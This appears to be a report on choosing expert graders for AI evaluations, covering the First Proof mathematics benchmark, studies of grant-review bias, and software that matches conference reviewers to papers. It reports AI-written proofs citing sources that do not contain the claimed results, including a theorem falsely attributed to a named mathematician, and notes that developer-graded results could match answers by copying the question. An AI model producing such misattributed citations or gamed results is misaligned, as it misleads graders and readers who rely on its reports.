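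Neither count shows how close the experts' own work was to each problem. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". Whoever made that selection was already grading the proofs before any outsider saw them, and readers can't know how many wrong ones that person rejected.

### How the second batch found its referees

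The second batch, in June 2026, was much more formal. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. One expert, suggested by the problem's author, checked each human proof. The organizers then ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and check their work: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus (Princeton). A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

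The problems' authors also suggested the referees for the AI solutions. After several rounds of invitations, the organizers had three referees for each problem, or 30 in all. They gave the solutions random animal names to hide which system had written them, and sent each one to two or three referees. The number depended on how intricate the solution looked to the editors, who asked the problems' authors for quick opinions.

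The referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. They could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, but had to reach their own judgments. Thirty people for two days amounts to 60 working days, or about a day and a half per solution, compared with the three to five minutes that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam allowed for a review. The editors then read the reports and gave each solution one of four verdicts:

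- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- Minor revisions: the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but repairing the flaw would take significant effort.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two counted as passes, so the line between minor and major revisions decided the score. When some referees asked where that line lay, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge repairing the error. The revisions were minor if the referee was confident enough in the repair that nobody would need to check it. A correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

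Under this test, a referee needs expertise close to the problem's subject both to find gaps in a proof and to judge how hard they are to fill. In the UCLA system's solution to problem 2, one referee noted an unclear step that turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A grader who didn't know the formula might have failed a correct proof.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
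|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

### Errors that took a specialist to see

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the AI solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones too briefly. The justification for a key step might be "standard arguments", or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result. A grader who knows only the broad field can check the routine steps but has to take the specialized ones on trust. Such a grader could verify 15 of a proof's 20 steps and not notice that the proof is worthless because the five hardest steps fail.

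The clearest example is ChatGPT's attempt at problem 5, about a heat equation with random disturbances. The task was to determine whether the equation has at most one invariant measure, or statistical steady state. The proof needed a certain property to hold from every starting state, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only from almost every one. Those exceptions have probability zero under the known steady state. However, a second steady state, which the proof was supposed to rule out, could consist entirely of them. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors wrote in their summary that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate."

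Catching other errors required knowing what the literature doesn't contain. ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8, on matroids (structures that generalize the idea of linear independence), presented its crucial step as a known fact with two citations. One cited source proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but recognized that nobody had published a proof and that finding one would take substantial work. In problem 3, on probability, ChatGPT cited sources for a lemma, but the sources didn't contain it. The referees saw that a slightly weaker version of the lemma was a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. A mathematician from another area could have found that the lemma was missing from the cited sources, but might have assumed that ChatGPT had cited the wrong paper for a true result.

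Not every error took such knowledge to catch. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. Any mathematician could have checked that paper and found that it contains no such theorem.

Since all the referees were specialists, the second batch can't show how many of these errors a mathematician from the same broad field but a different area would have missed. The solutions and the referees' reports are public, so an easy way to find out would be to give some of the rejected solutions to mathematicians from neighboring areas.

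### How often the referees disagreed

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a paper about another mathematical AI system, lists all 100 recommendations that the referees made. Referees of the same solution chose different grades in 9 of the 39 cases:

| Problem and system | Referees' recommendations | Editors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ProofCouncil | Flawless, minor | Minor |
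| 1, UCLA | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor |
| 1, ChatGPT | Flawless, minor | Minor |
| 4, ProofCouncil | Major, reject | Reject |
| 7, ProofCouncil | Flawless, flawless, minor | Flawless |
| 7, UCLA | Minor, minor, major | Minor |
| 7, ChatGPT | Flawless, minor, minor | Flawless |
| 7, Momus | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor |
| 8, ProofCouncil | Major, major, reject | Reject |

The true number may be seven, because Abouzaid and colleagues describe the referees of the UCLA and ChatGPT solutions to problem 1 as unanimous. Either way, UCLA's answer to problem 7 was the only solution whose referees disagreed about whether it should pass. Abouzaid and colleagues describe that answer as correct but far too long and badly written. If the one referee who voted for major revisions did so because of the writing, that vote broke the editors' rule.

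Agreement was far better than in the clinical studies, but the referees weren't fully independent. They worked in the same place and debated at least one borderline case, ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8. Many solutions were also easy to judge, including nine from Momus that every referee rejected.

Referees who agreed on the verdict also sometimes disagreed about the mathematics. For solutions that needed minor revisions, the organizers recorded whether each referee had found a mathematical error or gap, or only bad citations. In 8 of the 17 passing solutions, at least one referee reported an error or gap and another judged the mathematics correct. The errors were probably small, since all 17 passed. Still, in each of the 8, one specialist either caught a problem that another had missed or objected to sound mathematics.

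*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to test how well AI systems grade proofs. It left out one system's error-filled solutions and, as with the prostate biopsies, any cases on which the experts disagreed. This left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones, so a grader that rejected every proof would be right 81% of the time.

### Referees chosen by the problem's author

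Asking a problem's author to suggest referees is sensible, because few other people know who could follow the proof. But authors are likely to suggest people who share their methods and their view of what counts as a solution. If they also share a mistaken belief, the expert who checks the human proof and the referees who grade the AI's proof could miss the same error.

ProofCouncil's result on Problem 3 depended on what counted as a solution. The problem is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality holds. Its authors could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although they suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also showed that the inequality can fail for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Neither answered the whole question, but all three referees recommended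 minor revisions and called ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and new. That seems fair by the standards of the field, but a grader who read the question literally would have failed the answer, and ProofCouncil would have passed five problems instead of six. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as six or seven, because some answers fell near a "somewhat murky threshold".

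The verdicts show little sign that nominated referees were harsh toward unfamiliar methods. ProofCouncil solved problem 5 by a different route from the human authors, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless. On problem 9, three systems' answers passed even though they differed from the human solution and from each other.

Momus's unfamiliar style may have kept its solution to problem 7 from getting the top rating. The solution received the same three recommendations as ChatGPT's, but the editors rated ChatGPT's flawless and asked for minor revisions to Momus's. One referee had ranked ChatGPT's among the two "most like a mathematician", while Momus's used odd notation and phrases such as "it structurally mandates". Both solutions passed, so the difference didn't affect the score.

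One referee seems to have written the problem being graded, which is the closest level of match. Richard Schwartz contributed problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had settled in an earlier paper. The UCLA system's solution followed that paper's argument and labels without citing it. A referee "whose identity can be deduced from the review" complained that the solution cited other papers but not "mine".

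An author in this position is the best person to recognize borrowed ideas, but also has a personal stake in getting credit for them. The editors' rule limited the effect of any resentment, because missing citations alone couldn't lower a correct proof's grade below minor revisions. All three referees passed the UCLA solution. ProofCouncil's solution borrowed from the same paper, and Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal applying ordinary standards would probably have rejected it immediately for such copying.

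Problem authors may also prefer proofs that resemble their own, or dislike seeing a machine solve in hours what took them months. A single case can't show how common either reaction is, but studies of grant review offer better evidence on bias among reviewers whose own work is close to what they review. A second panel, chosen without the authors' help, could grade the same solutions to test whether the nominations affected the grades.

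### The third batch

First Proof published its third batch of results on October 14, 2026. Referees again graded anonymized solutions to ten unpublished problems, but this time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). This avoids the second batch's awkward "minor revisions" category, which covered both mathematical slips and missing references. Separate scores could also let organizers use specialists for correctness and attribution and ask a wider group of mathematicians to judge exposition.

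Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. ProofCouncil got 9 of the 10 problems right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 7. MerLean, another academic harness, got 4, and Anthropic's Siege got 3. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, got none. First Proof (2026) reports that only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations, compared with 7 of ProofCouncil's.

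When one referee knows more than the others, as happened in some reviews of Humanity's Last Exam, averaging the scores can give that referee's objection too little weight. If two referees gave a proof 1 and the third found a serious gap and gave it −0.5, the average would be 0.5 and the proof would pass. An editor who reads the reports can give such an objection more weight.

Negative scores also gave systems a reason to leave a problem blank when they couldn't solve it. Siege declined five problems and scored zero on each. Because each solution needed two or three referees, this saved 10–15 specialist reports.

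The scores are hard to compare with results that developers grade themselves. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that its own system also solved nine of the third batch's problems. A language model graded those results by comparing the system's conclusions with the published answers, and the paper acknowledges that this was not a review of the proofs. In the second batch, where the paper used similar comparisons, four of the ten problems already stated the conclusion and asked only for a proof, so a system could match the answer by copying the question.

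## Grant review: what closeness adds and what it distorts

First Proof did not settle whether experts are harsher or kinder toward work that resembles their own. Research on grant review offers better evidence, but two of the main studies seem to conflict. In an experiment at a medical school, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own research. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), applicants were more likely to get funding when influential reviewers worked in the applicants' area.

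### An experiment with random assignment

The experiment was part of a real grant competition at an American medical school for research ideas on diseases of the endocrine system, the glands that produce hormones. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers worked alone and rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. Some had published on endocrine disease, some had only written papers with people who had, and some had no connection to it.

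To measure how far each reviewer's expertise was from each proposal, the researchers used Medical Subject Headings, the standard terms that librarians use to index medical papers. A professional librarian assigned such terms to every proposal, and the reviewers' published papers already had them. The researchers then compared the two sets of terms by calculating

cos θ = Σpᵢeᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² · √Σeᵢ²)

Here pᵢ is 1 if the proposal has term i and 0 if it doesn't, and eᵢ is the number of the reviewer's papers with that term. A smaller angle θ means a closer match. Suppose a proposal has the terms "diabetes", "insulin" and "mice". A reviewer with ten papers that all carry the terms "diabetes" and "insulin" is at an angle of about 35 degrees. One with two papers on diabetes and 20 on bone fractures is at about 87 degrees, close to the maximum of 90. (Conference organizers compute similar measures from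 the text of reviewers' papers.)

The researchers ranked all the reviewer-proposal pairs from closest to most distant. After adjusting for differences in reviewers' strictness and proposals' quality, they found that scores rose by 0.86 points from the closest end of the ranking to the most distant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5. This rise is about half of the standard deviation in scores that remained after the same adjustments, so closeness mattered, but reviewers also disagreed for many other reasons.

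Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists gave lower scores because they noticed more problems. Any medical researcher may see a proposal's benefits, but it may take a specialist to see that the experiment won't work. The researchers also considered whether reviewers were marking down competitors. That might make reviewers especially harsh on the closest proposals, but scores changed steadily with distance. There was also no clear difference between senior and junior reviewers, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

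The lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate, because nobody knew how good the proposals were. Specialists may have been too harsh, or outsiders too generous. When the researchers ranked the proposals using only the closest reviewers' scores, the average proposal moved 31.8 places from its position in the ranking by all reviewers. That is a big change, since two random rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average, but some of it must be noise from using fewer scores. Removing some of that noise made the specialists' ranking differ even more from the overall one among the best proposals. This suggests the specialists were responding to something real, but it doesn't show that they were right.

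Reviewers further from a proposal's subject gave higher scores on average, but their scores weren't noticeably more scattered. An organizer can't remove this shared generosity by hiring more outsiders, whereas errors from uncertainty alone should largely cancel out over many reviews.

The same study found that reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. It measured novelty as the share of a proposal's pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in earlier papers. Unlike distance, novelty doesn't depend on who reviews the proposal. The evidence on novelty is also weaker. It comes from 689 scores, and the researchers couldn't randomly vary how novel the proposals were. The raw correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, so the result depends heavily on statistical adjustments for other differences between proposals. The study also didn't find that closer reviewers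 were especially hard on novel work, so it doesn't show that specialists resist new ideas more than other reviewers do.

### Reviewers who rate their own expertise

Specialists also gave harsher scores in ordinary grant review, where reviewers knew the applicants' names. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) analyzed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers rated their own expertise on a five-point scale, from applications in their specific area of research to those outside their discipline. Those who claimed more expertise tended to give worse scores, although the seniority of the reviewer and applicant could affect this pattern.

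This study is less conclusive than the experiment. The organizers had chosen reviewers for their expertise, and 90% rated their expertise in roughly the top quarter of the scale, so the study provides little evidence about outsiders. Reviewers who are sure of their expertise may also be more willing to criticize, and finding several flaws in a proposal may make a reviewer feel more expert. Most reviewers assessed only one or two applications, which makes it hard to separate a reviewer's general strictness from the effect of knowing the topic.

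### Information and bias at the NIH

A reviewer whose work is close to an applicant's may have better information about the application but may also want that kind of research funded. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found both effects in NIH review committees. Her draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains how she separated them using almost 100,000 grant applications.

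She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To measure an application's quality, she found papers by the applicant whose wording matched the proposal and counted how often other papers later cited them. She could do this for rejected applications too, because applicants for these grants had often nearly finished the research when they applied, and they published it even without the grant.

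Good scientists get cited more, so applicants with many close reviewers may have better proposals. Each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have less influence. To separate the effect of closeness from that of quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. Suppose two applicants have each been cited by two members, both permanent for one applicant and both temporary for the other. The first applicant has closer ties to influential members but shouldn't, on average, have a better proposal.

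Li could then tell information from bias by looking at which applicants benefited. Better information helps strong applications and hurts weak ones, while favoritism helps both. A simplified version of the idea is

chance of funding = a + b·R + c·Q + d·R·Q

R is 1 if an influential reviewer is close to the applicant and 0 otherwise, and Q is the application's quality compared with the average. b measures favoritism, and d measures how much better the committee distinguishes good applications from bad ones when it has a close reviewer. For example, if b is 1 percentage point and d is 2, a close reviewer raises a strong application's (Q = 1) chance of success by 3 points and lowers a weak one's (Q = −1) by 1 point.

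According to the draft, each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, for example from 20% to 20.6%. This is the overall effect of closeness, not of favoritism alone. Raising an application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation had an equally large effect. If the effect of quality is roughly linear, even a full standard deviation would raise the chance only from 20% to about 22.5%, so measured quality had a fairly weak influence on funding. The correlation Li used to measure how well committees recognized good work was over 50% higher when at least one permanent member was close to the applicant.

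Li estimates that the gains from better information slightly outweighed the losses from bias. By the draft's estimate, ignoring these close ties would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2–3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives around 3% for the published study. In the published abstract, which is a little more cautious than the draft, the benefits "weakly dominate" the costs.

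Even that small advantage may be overstated, because citations partly measure popularity within a field. Close reviewers may be better at predicting which papers their colleagues will cite without being better at recognizing good research. The estimate also leaves out some harms of bias. Li told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that scientists who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications.

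### Why specialists can be both harsher and biased in favor

| | Boudreau and colleagues | Gallo and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of closeness | Shared subject terms | Reviewer's own rating | Reviewer had cited the applicant |
| Applicant's name visible | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Individual score | Individual score | Committee's funding decision |
| Effect of closeness | Lower score | Lower score | Better chance of funding |

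Hiding names prevents reviewers from favoring people they know, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gallo's reviewers knew the names and were still harsher on work they knew well. They also worked separately, whereas the NIH's committees discussed applications before voting, so a member who favored an application could persuade others to support it.

The measures of closeness also capture different relationships. Two scientists who have argued for years about the cause of a disease will share many subject terms, so Boudreau's measure treats them as close. Li's measure uses citations, which more often mean that the reviewer found the applicant's work useful, so Li's close reviewers were more likely to be allies.

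The same reviewer could produce both results. Suppose outsiders give each of five diabetes proposals a 7. A diabetes specialist sees further problems in all of them and takes a point off each, but adds 1.5 points to the one that uses the specialist's own method. The specialist's four 6s and one 7.5 average 6.3, which is lower than the outsiders' average, even though the specialist scored the proposal with the familiar method higher than the outsiders did. Health Research Alliance's *Types of Bias* (2024), a training handout for reviewers, defines "expertise bias" to include both judging work more harshly than non-experts do and preferring approaches like one's own.

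### What this means for grading AI

Specialists probably grade AI answers more harshly too, since noticing a flaw doesn't depend on who made it. If specialists grade one system and generalists grade another, the first may get a lower score even if its answers are equally good. The simplest solution is to have the same people grade every system's answers to a given question. When that isn't possible, an organizer could adjust scores for each grader's strictness and distance from the topic, as Boudreau and colleagues suggest for grants.

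A known answer makes it easier to tell whether a grader's harshness is justified. Specialists who reject more wrong answers and still pass the right ones have better information, but if they also reject more right answers, some of their harshness is a mistake. The grant studies couldn't make this distinction directly, and their reviewers were judging how promising a project was, which is more open to opinion than whether a diagnosis or proof is correct.

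Favoritism toward an applicant mostly disappears in AI grading, because usually no colleague's career or laboratory depends on the result. But a grader can still favor a method or school of thought. A statistician who prefers Bayesian methods may be more forgiving of an AI system's Bayesian analysis than of an equally flawed one that uses another approach. Graders may also favor answers that cite their own papers, or resent answers that don't, like the First Proof referee who complained about a missing citation.

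This kind of favoritism can distort a comparison even if the specialist is the more accurate grader. Suppose two AI systems are each right 60% of the time, but only System A uses the specialist's preferred method. As before, s and t are a grader's chances of passing a right answer and rejecting a wrong one. The numbers are invented:

| Grader and system | s | t | Answers judged correctly | Measured success rate |
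|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, either system | 0.85 | 0.60 | 75% | 67% |
| Specialist, System A | 0.97 | 0.70 | 86% | 70% |
| Specialist, System B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 88% | 60% |

The specialist judges more answers correctly for both systems but reports a 10-point difference between them, even though they are equally good. The outsider makes more mistakes but correctly reports a tie. An organizer who mainly wants to know which answers are right should therefore choose the specialist. An organizer who wants to rank systems also needs to know whether the systems' methods differ in ways the specialist cares about.

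Replacing specialists with outsiders to avoid this bias would lose useful information. A better option is to use two specialists from different schools of thought and examine the answers they disagree on. Organizers can also test for favoritism by having graders score equally wrong answers, some of which use the graders' preferred method.

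## Conference reviewing: computing who should judge what

Boudreau and colleagues calculated how far reviewers' expertise was from the subject of grant proposals to study the effect of that distance. Large computer-science conferences make a similar calculation to decide who reviews what. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes one stage of the 2022 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, in which the organizers had to match 8,450 papers with 3,145 senior reviewers. There were 26.6 million possible pairs, far too many to consider by hand.

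Conferences use software to match reviewers to papers. For every reviewer-paper pair, the software computes a similarity score, which estimates how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper. It then searches for the assignment with the highest total score. An AI evaluation could use the same method to route items to graders.

### How the scores are made

Similarity scores can be based on the text of reviewers' past papers, the subject areas that reviewers and authors pick from a list, and bids, in which reviewers state how much they want to review a particular paper.

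The Toronto Paper Matching System, which many conferences use, compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 10,000 papers, a standard formula gives a word found in 10 of them about ten times the weight of a word found in 5,000. Two papers that mention matroids are therefore rated more similar than two that mention networks.

Word overlap can mislead, because different fields use the same words. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a paper called "Theory of Information Dissemination in Social Networks". It might seem to suit a researcher in information theory, who may know nothing about social networks.

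SPECTER, a newer method, uses a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a long list of numbers. Its developers trained the model on citations, so that papers linked by a citation tend to get similar lists. It can therefore match related papers even if they have few words in common.

Organizers then have to combine the text score with the other information. AAAI's basic formula in 2022 was

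score = (0.75·T + 0.25·K)^(1/B)

T is the text score and K the subject-area score, both between 0 and 1. B was 0.05 for a bid of "not willing", 1 for no bid, 1.5 for "in a pinch", 2.5 for "willing" and 4 for "eager".

The bid can outweigh the other two. Suppose one reviewer has T and K of 0.7 for a paper but hasn't bid on it, and another has T and K of 0.3 but is eager. The first gets a score of 0.70 and the second gets 0.74, so the software ranks the second higher even though their expertise matches the paper less closely. If the first reviewer were unwilling, their score would fall below 0.001. Saveski and colleagues point out that organizers have usually chosen such formulas by checking a few of the resulting assignments, because they had no systematic way to compare the formulas.

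### Finding the best assignment

Once the scores exist, it might seem natural to take the best pair, then the best remaining pair, and so on. A small example shows why this can go wrong. Three graders each have to judge one of three items:

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Grader 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Grader 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The highest score is 0.9, so Grader 1 gets item A. The best remaining pair is Grader 3 with item C, at 0.6. That leaves Grader 2 with item B, at 0.3, for a total of 1.8. But Grader 1 is almost as good on item B as on item A, while Grader 2 is useful only on item A. Swapping their items raises the total to 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2 and the lowest score from 0.3 to 0.6.

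Conferences find the best total by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Let S(r, p) be the similarity score of reviewer r for paper p, and let Z(r, p) be 1 if that reviewer gets that paper and 0 otherwise. The program is

maximize Σ S(r, p)·Z(r, p), added up over all reviewers and papers,

under these conditions:

- For every paper, the Z values add up to ℓ, the number of reviewers each paper needs.
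- For every reviewer, the Z values add up to no more than k, the most papers one person can take.
- Z(r, p) = 0 for every pair with a conflict of interest.
- Every Z(r, p) lies between 0 and 1.

In the example above, ℓ and k are both 1. The last condition allows fractional assignments, but the structure of the problem guarantees that at least one of the best solutions uses only zeros and ones. The assignment can therefore be solved as a linear program, which computers can do quickly even when the program is large, while problems that require whole numbers are often much harder.

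The largest total isn't always the best assignment, however. Take two graders and two items:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Grader 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Giving A to Grader 1 and B to Grader 2 adds up to 1.1. The other assignment gives both items a grader at 0.5, but the program rejects it because it adds up to only 1.0. Item A therefore gets a better match, though it would have had a reasonable grader anyway, while item B gets a grader who knows almost nothing about it. Stelmakh and colleagues note that on a larger scale, this method can give some papers only unsuitable reviewers even when a more balanced assignment exists.

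This is usually a bad tradeoff for AI evaluation, because a grade from someone close to guessing is nearly worthless, and a slightly better match on another item doesn't make up for it. Some researchers have designed programs that aim for fairness between papers, for instance by improving the match for the paper with the least suitable reviewers. A simpler remedy is to forbid any pairing of grader and item that scores below a minimum. With a minimum of 0.4, the program would have to choose the assignment that gives both items 0.5. If no assignment meets the minimum, the program has no solution, and the organizer learns before grading starts that the pool lacks the right people.

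### How often the scores are wrong

The program treats the scores as correct. To test their accuracy, Stelmakh and colleagues asked 58 computer scientists to recall five to ten papers they had read in the past year and rate their expertise in reviewing each one. The scale ran from 1 ("I am not qualified to review this paper") to 5, in steps of 0.25. This produced 477 ratings of 463 papers, none written by the participant who rated it.

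The researchers then took pairs of papers that the same person had rated and checked whether each method gave the higher score to the paper that the person knew better. In easy pairs, one rating was at least 4 and the other at most 2. In hard pairs, both ratings were at least 4 but they differed. Random guessing would get the order wrong half the time.

| Method | Errors in 261 easy pairs | Errors in 417 hard pairs |
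|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, titles and abstracts | 20% | 38% |
| Word overlap, full texts | 16% | 36% |
| ELMo, a general-purpose language model | 30% | 43% |
| SPECTER | 15% | 43% |
| SPECTER+MFR, which represents several aspects of each paper | 12% | 40% |

The methods tested, including one from a computational linguistics association, had error rates of 12% to 30% on easy pairs and 36% to 43% on hard ones. Similarity scores can therefore usually separate papers a person is qualified to review from papers they aren't, but they are a poor guide to which of two familiar papers the person knows better. They are more useful for finding a grader in the same subfield than one who works on the exact topic. The differences between the better methods are small enough to be due to chance.

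These rates may be too pessimistic for an ordinary conference, because the researchers asked participants to include papers that might fool the software. The sample was also narrow, as about 40% of the participants worked or studied at Carnegie Mellon University.

On the other hand, even a low error rate can lead to bad assignments in a large pool. Suppose a paper has one suitable reviewer and 3,000 unsuitable ones, and each unsuitable reviewer has only a 1% chance of getting a higher score than the suitable one. On average, 30 of them will. Because the program selects for high scores, it is especially likely to pick people whose scores are too high by mistake.

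Another limitation is that the test only compares two papers for one reviewer, while the program also has to compare two reviewers for one paper. A method could rank every reviewer's papers correctly and still give prolific authors higher scores than other reviewers, because they have written more papers that might resemble the new one.

### What random assignments can show

Even with a perfect similarity score, organizers wouldn't know how much weight to give it relative to bids. Testing each formula for combining the two at a separate conference would be slow and expensive, but Saveski and colleagues found a way to compare formulas using data from past conferences.

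The method depends on a precaution against fraud. Some reviewers had conspired to get assigned to each other's papers and praise them. To make this harder, some conferences limit the probability that any reviewer will receive any particular paper. At AAAI in 2022 the limit was 52%, even for a reviewer with a perfect score for the paper. The software therefore made some assignments that a different formula would have preferred, and the reviews from those assignments show how that formula might have worked.

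Suppose each of four papers was equally likely to go to a reviewer with similar past work or to one who had bid eagerly, and two went to each kind. The reviewers with similar work rated their own expertise at 4 and 3, and the eager bidders rated theirs at 2 and 3, for an average of 3.0. A policy that always chose similar work would have made the first two assignments twice as likely and the other two impossible. Each review's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, which is 2 for the first two reviews and 0 for the others. The estimated average expertise under the new policy is (2·4 + 2·3 + 0·2 + 0·3)/4 = 3.5.

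This calculation fails for pairs that the old policy could never produce, because there are no reviews to reweight. For these pairs, the researchers calculated a range of possible results. The widest range allows the missing ratings to take any value on the scale. To narrow it, they assumed either that a pair whose text, subject and bid scores all equaled or exceeded another pair's would have at least as good a review, or that pairs with similar scores would have similar reviews. The first assumption is only roughly true. With expertise as the outcome, it held in about 80% of the comparisons that could be checked at a small workshop and 76% at AAAI.

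The 2021 workshop was on differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data, and had 95 papers and 35 reviewers. Its formula gave equal weight to text and bids. Raising the weight on text to between 75% and 90% would have significantly increased reviewers' average expertise, and this result held even with the widest range. Above 90%, the new assignments differed too much from the real ones for a firm estimate.

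The evidence from AAAI is weaker. There, giving text a weight of 25% or less relative to subject areas would probably have led to worse matches. The conference used 75%, and it was unclear whether a much higher weight would have helped. There were also signs that giving more weight to positive bids would have raised expertise slightly, so the study doesn't show that bids are useless. Removing randomization would have improved average expertise only slightly at either venue.

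But the study measured expertise by asking reviewers to rate how well the paper fitted their expertise and how confident they were in their review. Nobody checked whether the reviews were right. A reviewer may feel expert because the paper's vocabulary is familiar, and that same overlap in vocabulary may be why the software gave the pair a high score. The study therefore supports text matching as a way to find people who consider themselves close to a topic. It doesn't show whether such people judge more accurately, a question that a study of AI-written research ideas helps to answer.

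### RATE, MERIT and P2R

By 2026, researchers were using large language models to describe reviewers' expertise in more detail. *RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a reviewer's papers from the past two years. A language model extracts keywords from each paper and combines them into one profile, keeping repetitions, so a keyword from five papers appears five times. The system then compares the profile with the new paper.

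RATE profiles address a weakness of methods that assess reviewers' expertise by their single most similar paper. Someone who works on AI systems that look up documents may once have helped with a paper on graphs. That one paper would make them seem well suited to every submission on graphs. In their RATE profile, only a small minority of the keywords would be about graphs.

*MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list three to six kinds of expertise that a submitted paper requires and to mark one or two of them as core. A reviewer counts as suitable if their publications show at least one core kind and at least one other. For the LMNA item, the core expertise might be the management of inherited heart-muscle disease, with defibrillators and electrical conduction as secondary requirements. A general cardiologist could meet both secondary requirements and still be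 unsuitable for lack of the core one. An ordinary similarity score might miss this, because it adds up all the overlap without distinguishing core from secondary expertise.

MERIT trained a small language model to make these judgments, rewarding it only when its verdict agreed with the evidence it had listed. Running that model on every reviewer-paper pair would take too much computation at a large conference, so MERIT used the model's verdicts to train a faster system that produces similarity scores.

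Yang and colleagues tested their system, RATE and older methods on the same two sets of self-ratings. One is Stelmakh's. The other is LR-Bench, for which Liu's team had emailed researchers the titles and abstracts of recent papers and collected 1,055 ratings from 406 people. The table shows how often each method put two options in the right order:

| Method | Stelmakh's data: which paper suits the reviewer | LR-Bench: which paper suits the reviewer | LR-Bench: which reviewer suits the paper |
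|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 71.9% | 72.0% | 66.2% |
| SPECTER | 71.5% | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| RATE | 80.1% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| MERIT | 81.6% | 76.8% | 75.0% |

The last column is the most relevant to an organizer choosing a grader for an item. RATE and MERIT tie there, about 9 points above word overlap and 2 above SPECTER, but the column is based on only about 150 comparisons. Each comparison is also between ratings by different people, one of whom may call themselves an expert more readily than the other.

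MERIT's lead over RATE is too small to rely on. SciNCL, another method trained on citations, scored 78.6% on Stelmakh's data when Liu's team tested it and 73.4% when Yang's team did, possibly because the teams combined each reviewer's papers differently. That difference is more than three times MERIT's lead over RATE on the same data. The same four authors are on both teams, so neither system has had an independent test here.

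In a blind comparison, human experts looked at the top three reviewers that RATE and word overlap each suggested for 100 papers. They preferred RATE's list for 42% of the papers and the word-overlap list for 8%, and saw no difference for the remaining half. RATE is probably worth using if it is easy to install, but a simple word-matching tool would often give equally good suggestions.

Asking a chatbot whether someone is qualified is a poor substitute for these systems. Yang and colleagues tested this on 610 reviewer-paper pairs, counting a reviewer as suitable if they had rated their own expertise 4 or 5. The published rates imply that 254 pairs met this standard. Qwen3.5-Plus, a large general-purpose model, labeled about 481 of the 610 pairs suitable, and 243 of those met the standard. MERIT's much smaller model labeled about 335 suitable, and 208 of those met it. MERIT's model was more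 selective, but more than a third of the reviewers it approved didn't consider themselves well qualified.

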